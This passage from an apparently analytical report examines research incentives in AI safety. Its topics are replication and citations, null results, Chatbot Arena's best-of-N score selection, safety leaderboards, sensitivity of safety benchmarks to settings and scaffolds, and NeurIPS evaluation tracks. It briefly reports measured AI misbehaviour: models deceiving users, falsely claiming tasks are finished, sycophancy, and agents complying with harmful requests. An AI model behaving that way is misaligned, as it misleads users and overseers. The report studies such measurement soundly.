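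With this model, Raff found no relationship between replication and citations in psychology, economics or social science, and a positive one in medicine. The model explained between 19% and 41% of the variation, depending on the data, while the best pooled negative binomial regression explained less than 0.5%.

For machine learning, Raff used the results of his earlier project, *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019). Between 2012 and 2017 he tried to implement 255 papers, published from 1984 onwards, without looking at the authors' code. He counted a paper as a success if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. Where a paper compared algorithms, he required at least 90% of the new algorithm's rankings to match. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%. Raff calls this "independent reproducibility", but it is replication in the sense used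 here because he wrote new code.

The machine learning papers that Raff managed to replicate were cited at a higher rate than those he could not, as were papers with released code. "Runaway successes", whose citations multiply year after year, were also more common among the papers that replicated. Raff charts these effects without giving numbers, so their direction is clearer than their size. He also chose many of the papers because they interested him, and another researcher might have replicated some that he could not. Clear writing may explain part of the link, since the most readable papers were also the most likely to replicate, and people may cite clear papers more anyway.

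### How both findings can hold

The two studies do disagree on psychology and economics. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy reported using 80 papers, but the data they released contained 139, and Raff could not work out how they had arrived at 80, even with their help. They probably included only the 41 psychology papers on which experts had placed bets. Adding the 18 economics papers and the 21 from *Nature* and *Science* gives 80, while using all 100 psychology papers gives 139. The gap in citations was small and not significant in psychology alone, so extra psychology papers would tend to hide a gap elsewhere. But Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report similar results with nearly all the psychology papers included.

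Raff's statistical objections are also weaker than they look. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's regressions allowed for differences between the three projects and used robust standard errors, which correct for a variance that differs from the mean. The bigger problem is that 80 papers with such uneven citation counts are too few to settle the question. Papers that fail to replicate in these fields may get more citations or about the same number, but there is little sign that they get many fewer.

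Machine learning could still differ, because researchers there often use a method before they cite it, or at least compare their own method with it, so they notice when it doesn't work. A psychologist can cite a surprising experiment for years without repeating it. Systems biology gives some support to this explanation, because its researchers also reuse one another's work, in the form of mathematical models of cells and organisms. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that reproducible models from 2013 to 2020 received 3.4 more citations on average than non-reproducible ones.

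Raff withheld the titles of the papers he had tested because he feared that people would take almost 100 failures as a verdict on their authors, some of them junior. He had already received some heated emails. Because the titles were not public, researchers could not have been reacting to his results when they cited one paper more than another, but they may have found out for themselves which methods worked.

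This is less reassuring for safety research than for machine learning in general. A safety finding, such as a claim that models deceive users in certain situations, is often more like a psychology result than a method, because people can cite it in an introduction or a policy report without running anything. If Paper B's original was a finding of this kind, readers might not be able to tell from its citations whether it was sound.

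### Citations to the replication itself

Even if replicable papers are cited more, the credit goes to the original authors. Researchers who replicate a paper need citations to the replication, and those seem to be scarcer.

Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers before and after a reported failure to replicate them. They estimated that the original papers then received 14% fewer citations than they otherwise would have, about 21 a year instead of 24, and that the decline grew over time. Papers are not chosen for replication at random, so other changes in the field could have contributed.

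If 12% of those 21 citations acknowledged the failure, as in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data, that would be two or three a year. At the 3% found in another study cited by Clark and colleagues, it would be fewer than one. These figures only roughly indicate how often people cite the replication, because some may cite it without the original and others may mention the failure but cite a different source. Even so, the original authors probably get many more citations from the paper that failed to replicate than the replicators get from showing that it failed.

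A paper that collects many replications earns more credit than a paper reporting one, but less credit per replication. Raff's 255 replication attempts over six years led to a main-track paper at NeurIPS in 2019 and a few later studies using the same data. That rewards a general study of replication well, but it gives nobody a reason to replicate one particular safety finding.

### What happens to null results

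The publisher Springer Nature surveyed 11,069 researchers across many fields about null results. *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, which reports part of the survey, lists 2,119 people who had submitted a manuscript based mainly on null results and another 1,489 who had null results and thought it important to share them, but had never tried to. At least 3,608 respondents, or just under a third, had produced null results. People who care about the subject were probably more likely to answer, so this share is a poor guide to researchers in general.

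Among those who had never tried to share their results, 69% thought journals were unlikely to accept null results, and 52% didn't know where to send them. Smaller shares expected fewer citations (35%), worried about their colleagues' opinion (21%) or feared direct harm to their careers (13%).

The people who did submit fared better than these fears suggest, since 58% said a journal had accepted their latest manuscript. But some had to try many journals. One Danish medical researcher reported trying 11 more over two years after an initial rejection, and had to make the paper sound less negative before one accepted it. Of those whose manuscripts were rejected, 93% thought the null results had played a part.

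Publishing null results helped more careers than it harmed. *The benefits of sharing null results*, another part of the survey, reports that among the 1,228 people whose manuscripts a journal had accepted, 20% saw a positive effect on their careers and 6% a negative one. Only 5% said that their citation counts had suffered. The accepted manuscripts probably include the strongest null results, so someone deciding whether to write up Paper A should expect somewhat less benefit. A machine learning student under pressure to publish at conferences may also not gain much from a journal article.

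Some personal accounts show effects that averages can't capture. An American materials scientist showed that an approach to removing sulphur from coal rested on false positives. Work on the approach practically stopped, so the paper drew few citations, though it improved the scientist's reputation for careful work. A physicist who showed that a famous group's method was unreliable in some cases lost a grant, though the paper went on to be well cited. The coal paper probably saved other researchers more time, despite having fewer citations.

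### Reforming research assessment

If universities and funders gave direct credit for null results, researchers would depend less on reviewers and citations. Few appear to do so. Only 9% of the Springer Nature respondents knew of recognition or incentives for publishing null results at their own institution. Respondents who knew of some kind of support were more likely to have shared their null results, though they may have looked for support because they already wanted to publish.

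The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), a largely European group of universities, funders and other organisations, wants assessment to rely less on publication metrics. Its *Evaluating negative and null results* (2026) suggests experiments for its members. Hiring and promotion committees could ask applicants for null results alongside their other work, and evaluators could give credit for null results in preprints. Funders could accept a final report that contains only null results and still pay the last instalment of the grant.

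CoARA also proposes studying whether the ratio of negative to positive publications could measure creativity or risk-taking. The ratio would be a bad basis for hiring, because a researcher could raise it by testing ideas that nobody expected to work.

These are proposals, with no results yet. CoARA expects resistance because universities care about rankings, which depend on publishing in prestigious venues, and because funders want to show impact. Tapolcai and colleagues recommend a different reform, in which Hungary would treat A* conference papers as equal to articles in the top tenth of journals. That would be fairer to Hungarian computer scientists, but it would also increase the reward for writing main-track papers, which already takes time they could spend on replications.

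In safety research, a change in funding would be the easiest to test, because a funder can decide what to pay for without waiting for conferences or universities to agree. If a grant covered four months' work on Paper B and the final payment did not depend on the outcome, its authors would lose less by choosing that paper. A doctoral student among them would still need papers that count towards the degree.

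## Leaderboards: Chatbot Arena and the ranking of models on safety tests

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by score on a shared test. Researchers can cite a high rank as evidence of strong performance, which influential papers tend to emphasise, and companies can advertise it. Only the best scores bring these benefits, so companies have a reason to run many tests and publish few of the results. Several organisations began ranking models on safety in the second half of 2026, and their rankings could create the same incentive.

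### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023, and it has since become a company called Arena. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 that is also common in sports and online gaming. Each model *i* has a strength πᵢ, and the chance that it beats model *j* is

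P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

Arena estimates the strengths of the models that best fit all the votes. Counting wins would be simpler, but it would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Suppose model X beats Y in two-thirds of their battles, and Y beats Z in three-quarters. X is then twice as strong as Y, and Y is three times as strong as Z, so X should beat Z six times out of seven even if the two never meet. Arena converts these strengths to a scale on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

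AI companies now pay Arena for detailed analysis of how visitors respond to their models. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Customers would probably pay less if the ranking didn't matter to them, although they are not buying places in it. Arena has a conflict of interest because it earns money from companies it ranks.

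### Private tests and unequal data

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the ranking in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of two million battles covering 243 models from 42 providers. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They began investigating when one of those models seemed to get fewer battles than its rivals.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that a few large companies privately tested many anonymous versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, then published only the score of the version they preferred. To count these versions, the researchers collected battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. This method is rough, since models sometimes get the answer wrong. They found 27 private versions from Meta shortly before the release of its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. The version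 of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that then reached second place was tuned for conversation and differed from the one Meta released to the public.

A company that runs its own model also gets data from the battles, because it can see every question visitors send to the model. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. The questions are useful for training because some of them recur. Of those asked in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word the next month.

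To estimate how much this data helps, the team trained three versions of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training mix. They compared each version with a Meta model on 500 difficult Arena questions, using another AI model as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% and then 49.9%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the version with the most Arena data scored slightly lower than the version with none (65.9% against 66.5%). Training on Arena data seems to have made the models better at pleasing Arena's visitors but not better in general.

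*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared at NeurIPS in 2025, so auditing a ranking can earn academic credit, at least when the ranking is famous.

### The gain from publishing only the best score

A company can gain from private testing even if all its versions are equally good. Suppose it tests N versions with the same true score. Each measured score differs from the true one by random noise, because only a limited number of people vote, and the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. Let M be the largest of the N noise terms, measured in units of *s*. For any positive number t,

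e^(t·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(tM)] ≤ N·e^(t²/2),

where E means the average over many repetitions. The first step is Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The second holds because e^(tM) is one of N positive terms and so cannot exceed their sum, and each term averages e^(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2.

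The right-hand side has its minimum, √(2 ln N), at t = √(2 ln N). So the best score exceeds the true score by at most *s*√(2 ln N) on average. The exact average is somewhat lower, as the table shows.

| Versions tested | Upper limit on the average gain | Exact average gain | Gain in points if *s* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.18*s* | 0.56*s* | 6 |
| 10 | 2.15*s* | 1.54*s* | 15 |
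| 27 | 2.57*s* | 2.00*s* | 20 |
| 50 | 2.80*s* | 2.25*s* | 22 |

Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Their 95% confidence intervals were about 20 points either way, so *s* was about 10 points. A model with a 20-point lead wins only 53% of battles, which few visitors would notice, but the lead can move it up several places.

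### Arena's reply and its current rules

In its reply, Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical models overlap, so their scores are consistent with each other. That is correct, but it does not answer the concern about selective reporting, because a developer that publishes only its best score benefits from this kind of noise.

Arena had a stronger case when it disputed the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues say in one passage that testing 10 versions raised the best score in their simulation by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. Arena objected that these figures depend on how widely the simulated scores varied, which Singh and colleagues chose. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. That estimate is closer to the table than it looks, because noise shrinks with the square root of the number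 of votes. If the identical models each had about 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires, tripling that number would cut *s* from 10 to about 6 and the gain from 50 tests to about 13 points.

Real versions also differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing among them is genuine. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise is still 10, the highest-scoring of 27 versions would score about 45 points above the average, of which about 36 would be real and 9 would be luck. Arena regards the real part as a service to everyone, and its operators said in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if testing helps companies match the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". Whether it is positive depends on what people vote for, which may well include flattery.

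Arena also said that any company may test as many versions as its systems can handle, that it had published its testing policy in March 2024, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025. It put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused Singh and colleagues of implying 8.8% by leaving out open-weight models. The published paper gives 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones, a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

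Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the rules in force since April 2026, still lets a company test several unreleased versions of a model and withdraw any of them. When the company releases one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes reduce the effect of luck on the score, but if Arena keeps the old votes in the calculation, a third of that effect remains in a score based on 1,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones. Arena also removes a model if the released version differs from the tested one, and publishes a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 models had quietly stopped appearing in battles, though Arena had officially retired only 47.

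Arena did not adopt their most important proposals, which were to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of private versions, such as to three at a time. It still shares private test results only with the company concerned. If a company tests 27 versions and publishes one score, it withholds 26 results, or 96%, which is close to the extreme case Rosenthal imagined for scientific journals in 1979. Many of these results are negative. They would show other researchers which changes made a model worse, or which changes people liked for bad reasons. Like researchers in a close race, the company has little incentive to tell its rivals what failed.

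### New rankings of safety

In October 2026 Arena introduced an alignment ranking. It covers whether models do things users did not ask for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

In December Arena also ranked AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) describes how Arena picked 735 harmful requests, such as help with scams or hacking, from 180,000 real conversations. It gave 15 open-weight models five attempts at each request in an environment cut off from the internet. The models complied in 15% of attempts on average, ranging from 3.6% for the safest to 44.2% for the least safe. On average, they complied at least once in five attempts with 28.8% of the requests. Which average is more relevant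 depends on whether an attacker would try again. Arena has not yet ranked closed models, such as GPT and Claude, in this way.

*Toward a safer future* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced another ranking in the same week. It combines five tests of whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering similar but harmless ones, since otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. The company left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right answer is a matter of judgement, and privacy because the right answer depends heavily on context. It plans to add them later, but for now a model that manipulates its users could still come first.

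### When the choice of settings decides which model is safer

Anyone who runs a safety test has to choose how to word the prompt, how many worked examples to include, how much randomness to allow in the answers and how to score them. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) studied how much these choices matter by running three small open-weight models (Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Yi 1.5) on five well-known tests. For four of the tests it used 48 combinations of settings, all drawn from common practice or the research literature. The fifth allowed only 12.

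For each pair of models, they counted how many combinations favoured each one. If 30 of the 48 favour the first model and 18 the second, then 18/48, or 37.5%, go against the majority. The table gives this percentage for the most contested pair on each test.

| Test | What it measures | Combinations | Share against the majority | Rankings of the three models obtained, out of 6 possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
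| TruthfulQA | repeating common misconceptions | 48 | 47.9% | 5 |
| BBQ | social bias | 48 | 43.8% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | implicit hate speech | 48 | 35.4% | 5 |
| XSTest | refusing harmless requests | 48 | 29.2% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | stereotypes | 12 | 25.0% | 3 |

On every test, changing only the settings could reverse which of two models looked safer. On XSTest, it could put the three models in any order. A company that tried all 48 combinations of settings and reported the most flattering one would again be choosing the best of N, but without needing to train a second model.

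The count of reversals gives a reversal by a single question the same weight as one by 20 percentage points, so some may be between models that are practically tied. Part of the effect on TruthfulQA and BBQ comes from switching between scoring the model's written answer and comparing the probabilities it assigns to each option. But with written answers alone, 36% of combinations still went against the majority on TruthfulQA for the most contested pair. When Li and colleagues excluded the more unusual settings, the reversals on CrowS-Pairs disappeared, while the figure for the other four tests stayed between 33% and 44%. All three models were small, and larger ones might be more stable.

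Scores also depend on the software used to run the tests. Li and colleagues ran Qwen through three popular evaluation packages with nominally the same settings, and its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. The packages implemented the tests differently, for example by scoring different kinds of answer. A replicator who uses a different package could easily conclude that the original finding was wrong.

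### Testing models as people use them

Companies often build a model into a larger program, or scaffold, that manages its work. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether this changes safety scores. The study ran six leading models from February 2026 on four tests, covering bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds: ReAct, which makes a model alternate between reasoning and acting; one in which several agents work together; and map-reduce, which splits a question among several copies of a model and combines their answers. Gringras registered the main design and analysis before collecting the data, which limits the freedom to pick flattering results afterwards. The main study contained 60,112 scored answers.

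The first two scaffolds each lowered the average share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as no real difference. Both are informative null results. Map-reduce lowered the share by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. This seems to be partly because splitting up a multiple-choice question usually removed the options, so the copies answered it as an open question.

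Gringras compared the two formats directly in a follow-up experiment of 4,400 answers, designed in advance but not formally registered. Models scored 19.6 points higher on sycophancy and 4.8 points higher on bias when the same questions had no answer options. The formats need different scoring methods, so this gap may not reflect a real change in behaviour. Either way, anyone comparing two companies' scores needs to know which format each company used.

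The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Meta's Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. A ranking of these two models based only on direct answers could be badly wrong about how they compare under map-reduce.

Gringras also estimated how consistently a combined score from the four tests would distinguish safer models from less safe ones, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The estimate was 0.251, with a confidence interval of 0 to 0.879. He rightly concludes that this is too uncertain for companies to base release decisions on a single combined score. One weakness is that he used Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, to build much of the software for the experiment. The main finding on map-reduce holds without Opus 4.6, but he asks for an independent team to replicate the study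 with software built by another model. Such a replication would be useful, but it would face all the problems of Paper B.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

A stable ranking can still measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models score better on safety tests simply because they are more capable. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results that varies most between models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety test and their ranking on this score, where 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse order.

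| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising moral norms) | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval (bias in decisions) | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | −66.8% |

For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, the two main American university admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. A company could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score by training a bigger model and present this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". Tests of bias were much less vulnerable to this, and the more capable models did worse on sycophancy.

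These figures describe models from 2024 and may have changed. Later work suggests that some of the problems remain, since Gringras found that only 33.8% of his 2026 models' direct answers on sycophancy were free of it, and 49% of the best model's. Li and colleagues compared the influence of the model and the settings on four tests, and only TruthfulQA scores depended more on the model. If this holds more widely, the safety tests that measure something other than capability may also be the hardest to run consistently, but results from three small models cannot establish that.

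Ren and colleagues recommend that people who build safety tests report the correlation between test scores and capability. Artificial Analysis has done something similar by charting its safety index against its measure of general intelligence.

### The effect on the supply of evaluations

Safety rankings have probably increased the number of published evaluations, because a ranking becomes outdated unless its maintainers test each major new model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, contains 17 tests and 78 reports, each on one model. Gray Swan says it publishes every result. These reports do much the same job as Paper C, and Gray Swan did not need a conference to accept them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes another tracker, which ranks models by how much it would cost an attacker to get around their safeguards reliably.

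Rankings can also serve some of the purpose of Paper B, because they involve running old tests on new models, but only for findings that a score can express. Outsiders cannot easily check the results, because Gray Swan keeps its questions secret to keep them out of training data. This precaution is sensible, but it rules out ordinary reproduction.

The increase is also uneven. A ranking needs one score per model, which favours harms that a test can count. It also usually uses one set of settings, because running all 48 combinations from *SafetyRepro* would cost up to 48 times as much. Few academics can expect much credit for maintaining a ranking, and they can get more by building a new test, for which NeurIPS has a separate track. Much of the routine testing therefore falls to companies that can earn money from it.

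As a result, Paper C has a harder time offering readers something new. If it runs the same tests as Gray Swan, readers can already find the results on a website, next to those of dozens of other models. Paper C would do better to report what a ranking leaves out, such as how the score changes with different settings, what happens inside a scaffold or after repeated attempts, and what the failures look like. An official would find this more useful than a place in a table, but it is less likely to attract attention. The winner of a ranking will advertise it, while nobody has much reason to advertise a careful report that a model's score lies between 60% and 80%.

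An official needs to know whether a model is safe enough, and cannot determine that from a ranking. The safest model in Arena's December ranking still complied with harmful requests in 3.6% of its attempts, or about 130 times.

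## The NeurIPS track for datasets, benchmarks and evaluations

In 2021, NeurIPS opened its Datasets and Benchmarks (D&B) Track, which gave researchers a natural place to publish new safety tests. A benchmark is a standard test, usually a set of questions or images with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. NeurIPS opened the track because too few researchers were building datasets and benchmarks, so the track's history shows whether they build more when a conference gives them credit for it.

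### Why NeurIPS founded the track

Vanschoren and Yeung (2021), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, reported that NeurIPS had recently accepted fewer than five papers a year that focused on new datasets, and only about ten that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. They blamed incentives for researchers to test their methods on a handful of popular datasets, where a record score helped to get a paper accepted. Tests on less familiar real-world data were harder to publish, so many algorithms had been tested only on toy problems.

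The reviewing rules were also designed for a different kind of paper. NeurIPS described main conference reviewing as focused on algorithmic advances, analysis and applications. Reviewers of a dataset need to check other things, such as how its makers collected it, whether it is biased and whether it will still be online in a few years. Datasets are often hard to review anonymously because many are hosted on websites that identify their owners, so the new track let reviewers see the authors' names. It also required authors to document their data in detail and take responsibility for maintaining it.

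Authors could publish descriptions of datasets in journals such as *Scientific Data*, but Vanschoren and Yeung thought that these journals paid too little attention to machine learning. An article there would probably have impressed fewer employers in the field than a NeurIPS paper.

In its first year, the track received 484 submissions and accepted 174 (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*). That is more than ten times the 15 or so dataset and benchmark papers that the main conference had been accepting each year. Some of the 174 would no doubt have appeared elsewhere without the track, but it clearly gave many of them a more prestigious venue.

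The credit also became more secure. According to NeurIPS's *Datasets and Benchmarks* page, the first year's papers had their own proceedings, but papers since 2022 have appeared in the main NeurIPS proceedings. If a university counts NeurIPS papers regardless of track, a paper on a new dataset now counts as much for a doctoral student as a paper on a new algorithm.

### Growth and selectivity

The track received 987 submissions in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). In 2025 that was about one for every eleven submissions to the main track.

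As the track grew, NeurIPS made it harder to get into. The acceptance rate fell from 36% in 2021 to 25.3% in 2024, almost the same as the main track's 25.8%. In 2025 the D&B chairs also recruited reviewers jointly with the main track and adopted most of its procedures, because they wanted to hold D&B papers to the same standard and protect the reputation of the proceedings.

Authors may gain from this, even though more of them are rejected. In the earlier calculation, a main-track paper worth 100 points earned its authors an average of 58 points over three attempts. If the D&B Track accepted half of its submissions and employers came to see it as second-tier, valuing its papers at 33 points, authors could expect only 29 points, assuming they could submit to three such venues.

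The chairs did find one important difference between the tracks. D&B papers tended to get higher scores, with less spread. The chairs suggested that this was because a dataset is less likely than an algorithm to be technically wrong, and because its value is more a matter of opinion, since a dataset that fills a gap in a small field may be worth as much as one on a popular problem. Area chairs therefore struggled to choose between papers with the same average score. In 2025 the chairs had senior area chairs rank the papers they oversaw and explain in writing the merits of any that scored below the track's average of 4.25 out of 6.

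They also said that a D&B paper should have impact and scientific relevance as well as being correct, and admitted that they needed to describe these criteria better. This is a problem for replications and evaluation reports, whose main strength is often careful work. If most submissions are correct, careful work doesn't set a paper apart, and the decision depends on a reviewer's idea of impact.

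### The 2025 rules on hosting and metadata

Others can reuse or check a test only if they can access it. In 2025 NeurIPS began requiring authors in its datasets and benchmarks track to host new datasets in lasting public repositories and describe them in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format. This let software check whether the links worked and whether the authors had stated a licence.

NeurIPS reports that over 80% of accepted papers hosted their data on Hugging Face, Kaggle, Dataverse or OpenML, and another 13% used their own sites or other custom arrangements. The most common gap in the metadata was the licence, which was missing in 11.9% of cases. Without one, other researchers may not know whether they can legally reuse the data. Few authors filled in an optional metadata extension covering how they had collected the data, its biases and any sensitive content, which is some of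 the most useful information for a safety test.

NeurIPS then ran a survey, which 851 authors and 155 reviewers answered. Among authors, 82% found the hosting process smooth and 63% thought the requirements had raised quality. On reviewing, 58% agreed that the new rules had made reviews fairer or more thorough, 15% saw little effect and 25% said review quality needed to improve. Dissatisfied authors complained that reviewers barely engaged with their replies, relied on AI-generated feedback and cared more about new methods than about real-world usefulness.

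That last complaint suggests that some reviewers applied the main track's preferences, perhaps because NeurIPS now recruited reviewers for both tracks together. It is hard to know how many did, because NeurIPS did not report how many of the roughly 210 people in the group made the complaint. The survey also went out after the decisions, when rejected authors had a reason to find fault with their reviewers.

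Of the reviewers who answered the survey, 77% found the datasets easy to access, but 11% had not looked at the data directly and had judged only the paper. The real proportion who did not look may be higher, because only about 6% of the track's 2,680 reviewers replied, and conscientious reviewers were probably more likely to do so. Automated checks can confirm that a file exists and has a licence, but someone still has to open it to find out whether the questions make sense.

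### What the 84% figure shows

NeurIPS also reported that 84% of the papers accepted in 2025 introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or evaluation. This is consistent with the track rewarding researchers more for making new tests than for using, checking or repairing old ones, but does not establish it.

First, the 84% figure covers only accepted papers. If 84% of submissions also contained new datasets, reviewers had no preference for or against them. The table shows what different shares would imply, assuming the track accepted 25% of submissions overall.

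| Submissions with a new dataset | Acceptance rate with a new dataset | Acceptance rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 13% |
| 84% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 23% | 40% |

In the first row, reviewers strongly favour new data. In the last, they prefer papers without it, but authors keep submitting datasets anyway. Any of the rows could be true, because NeurIPS did not publish the share of submissions with new data. In each case, the track publishes few papers that only check old tests.

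Second, "new dataset" covers several kinds of work. A researcher who finds hundreds of wrong answers in a popular safety test and releases a corrected version has both made a new dataset and repaired an old one. The remaining 16% is also mixed, and probably includes software tools and new metrics as well as audits. At an acceptance rate of 25%, that 16% would amount to about 80 papers, and fewer than that must have rerun or audited an existing test without adding data.

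The figure has hardly changed since the track began in 2021. By Vanschoren and Yeung's rough estimate, 55% of the papers accepted that year introduced datasets, 20% introduced benchmarks and 25% did both, so about 80% included a new dataset. The track's founders had explicitly welcomed audits of existing datasets, but audits were still uncommon four years later.

Reviews of the benchmarks give this reading more support. *SafetyPrompts* (2025), by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, examined 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. It found that developers announcing new models and the makers of popular benchmark collections used only a small fraction of these datasets, and that each developer chose its own set.

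Benchmark quality was also uneven. *BetterBench* (2024), by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices and found that most neither reported whether differences between models were statistically significant nor made their results easy to replicate. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, or whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. They found recurring problems in the choice of tasks and scoring that weakened the conclusions people drew from the benchmarks.

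These reviews cannot show that academic credit caused the problems, since a young field might produce many unused and flawed tests under any system of rewards. But credit does encourage such tests, because everyone who uses a test cites the people who built it, while someone who runs it on one more model or finds a mistake in it can expect few citations. *BetterBench* and the review by Bean and colleagues both appeared in the D&B Track, so researchers can earn credit there for checking tests. Both papers checked many tests at once, much as Raff did with replications. An audit of a single safety test has less to offer reviewers.

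New tests are useful when every model gets nearly full marks on the old ones, when the old questions leak into training data, or when new kinds of AI systems bring new dangers. But they make models harder to compare. Suppose ten teams each test five different models. If every team builds its own test, readers can compare models only within each team's five, which gives 100 pairs. If all ten teams use the same test in the same way, readers can compare any two of the 50 models, which gives 1,225 pairs. An official choosing between models would much prefer the shared test, provided it is sound. If it is flawed, the flaw affects all ten teams' results, so someone needs a reason to check it.

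### The 2026 change to Evaluations and Datasets

In 2026 NeurIPS renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets (E&D) and widened its scope. NeurIPS (2026) now defines evaluation as the processes, practices, tools and resources that people use to make evaluative claims about AI systems, including user studies, simulators, audits, metrics and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). NeurIPS argues that what researchers measure, and the assumptions behind it, often affect their conclusions as much as model design does. The settings that reversed rankings in *SafetyRepro* are an example.

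The track welcomes rigorous reproduction and stress-testing of earlier evaluations, studies of how benchmarks fail, comparisons of test designs, red-teaming studies and negative results. A paper's main contribution should be a better understanding of how people evaluate AI. It does not need to introduce a new model or "beat a baseline".

The track still accepts dataset submissions, but on stricter terms. Authors must explain what claims their data can support, under what assumptions and with what limitations. A paper that only releases a large collection of data, without saying what problem it addresses, probably does not belong in the track. Under the reviewer instructions, a dataset presented as an end in itself does not meet the bar for originality.

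The change in how reviewers judge each paper may be more important. Authors now choose one of eight contribution types, five for evaluations and three for datasets, and NeurIPS (2026) explains what quality, clarity, significance and originality mean for each. One type covers reproducibility, auditing and stress-testing, and its description lists replication studies first. Reviewers should ask whether the analysis is rigorous and systematic and, if the result is negative, whether the authors controlled the experiment carefully. Authors can show originality by exposing a failure or demonstrating the limits of an established practice. For a new benchmark, reviewers should ask whether another team could rerun it from the paper alone.

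These instructions address a weakness of the old track, which invited audits but apparently didn't tell reviewers how to judge them. Reviewers still have plenty of discretion, because NeurIPS describes the types as an aid to interpretation rather than a separate marking scheme and encourages reviewers to judge each paper as a whole. A reviewer who prefers new datasets can still find a replication insufficiently original. If the reform works, the share of accepted papers with new datasets should fall below 84%.

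The rules on openness also vary with the contribution. NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to release code if their main contribution is something that others will run, such as a test suite. Researchers who submit an audit or a negative result can withhold their code, as long as the paper contains enough detail for reviewers to assess the claims. This makes tests of a company's private system easier to publish but harder to reproduce. Researchers who submit datasets now have to fill in the metadata on bias, sensitive content and data collection that most of them skipped in 2025. Reviewing is double-blind unless a dataset cannot be made anonymous for scientific or ethical reasons.

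NeurIPS also bars E&D reviewers from using language models, although the main track is experimenting with approved AI assistance. The ban may please authors who complained about AI-generated feedback the year before.

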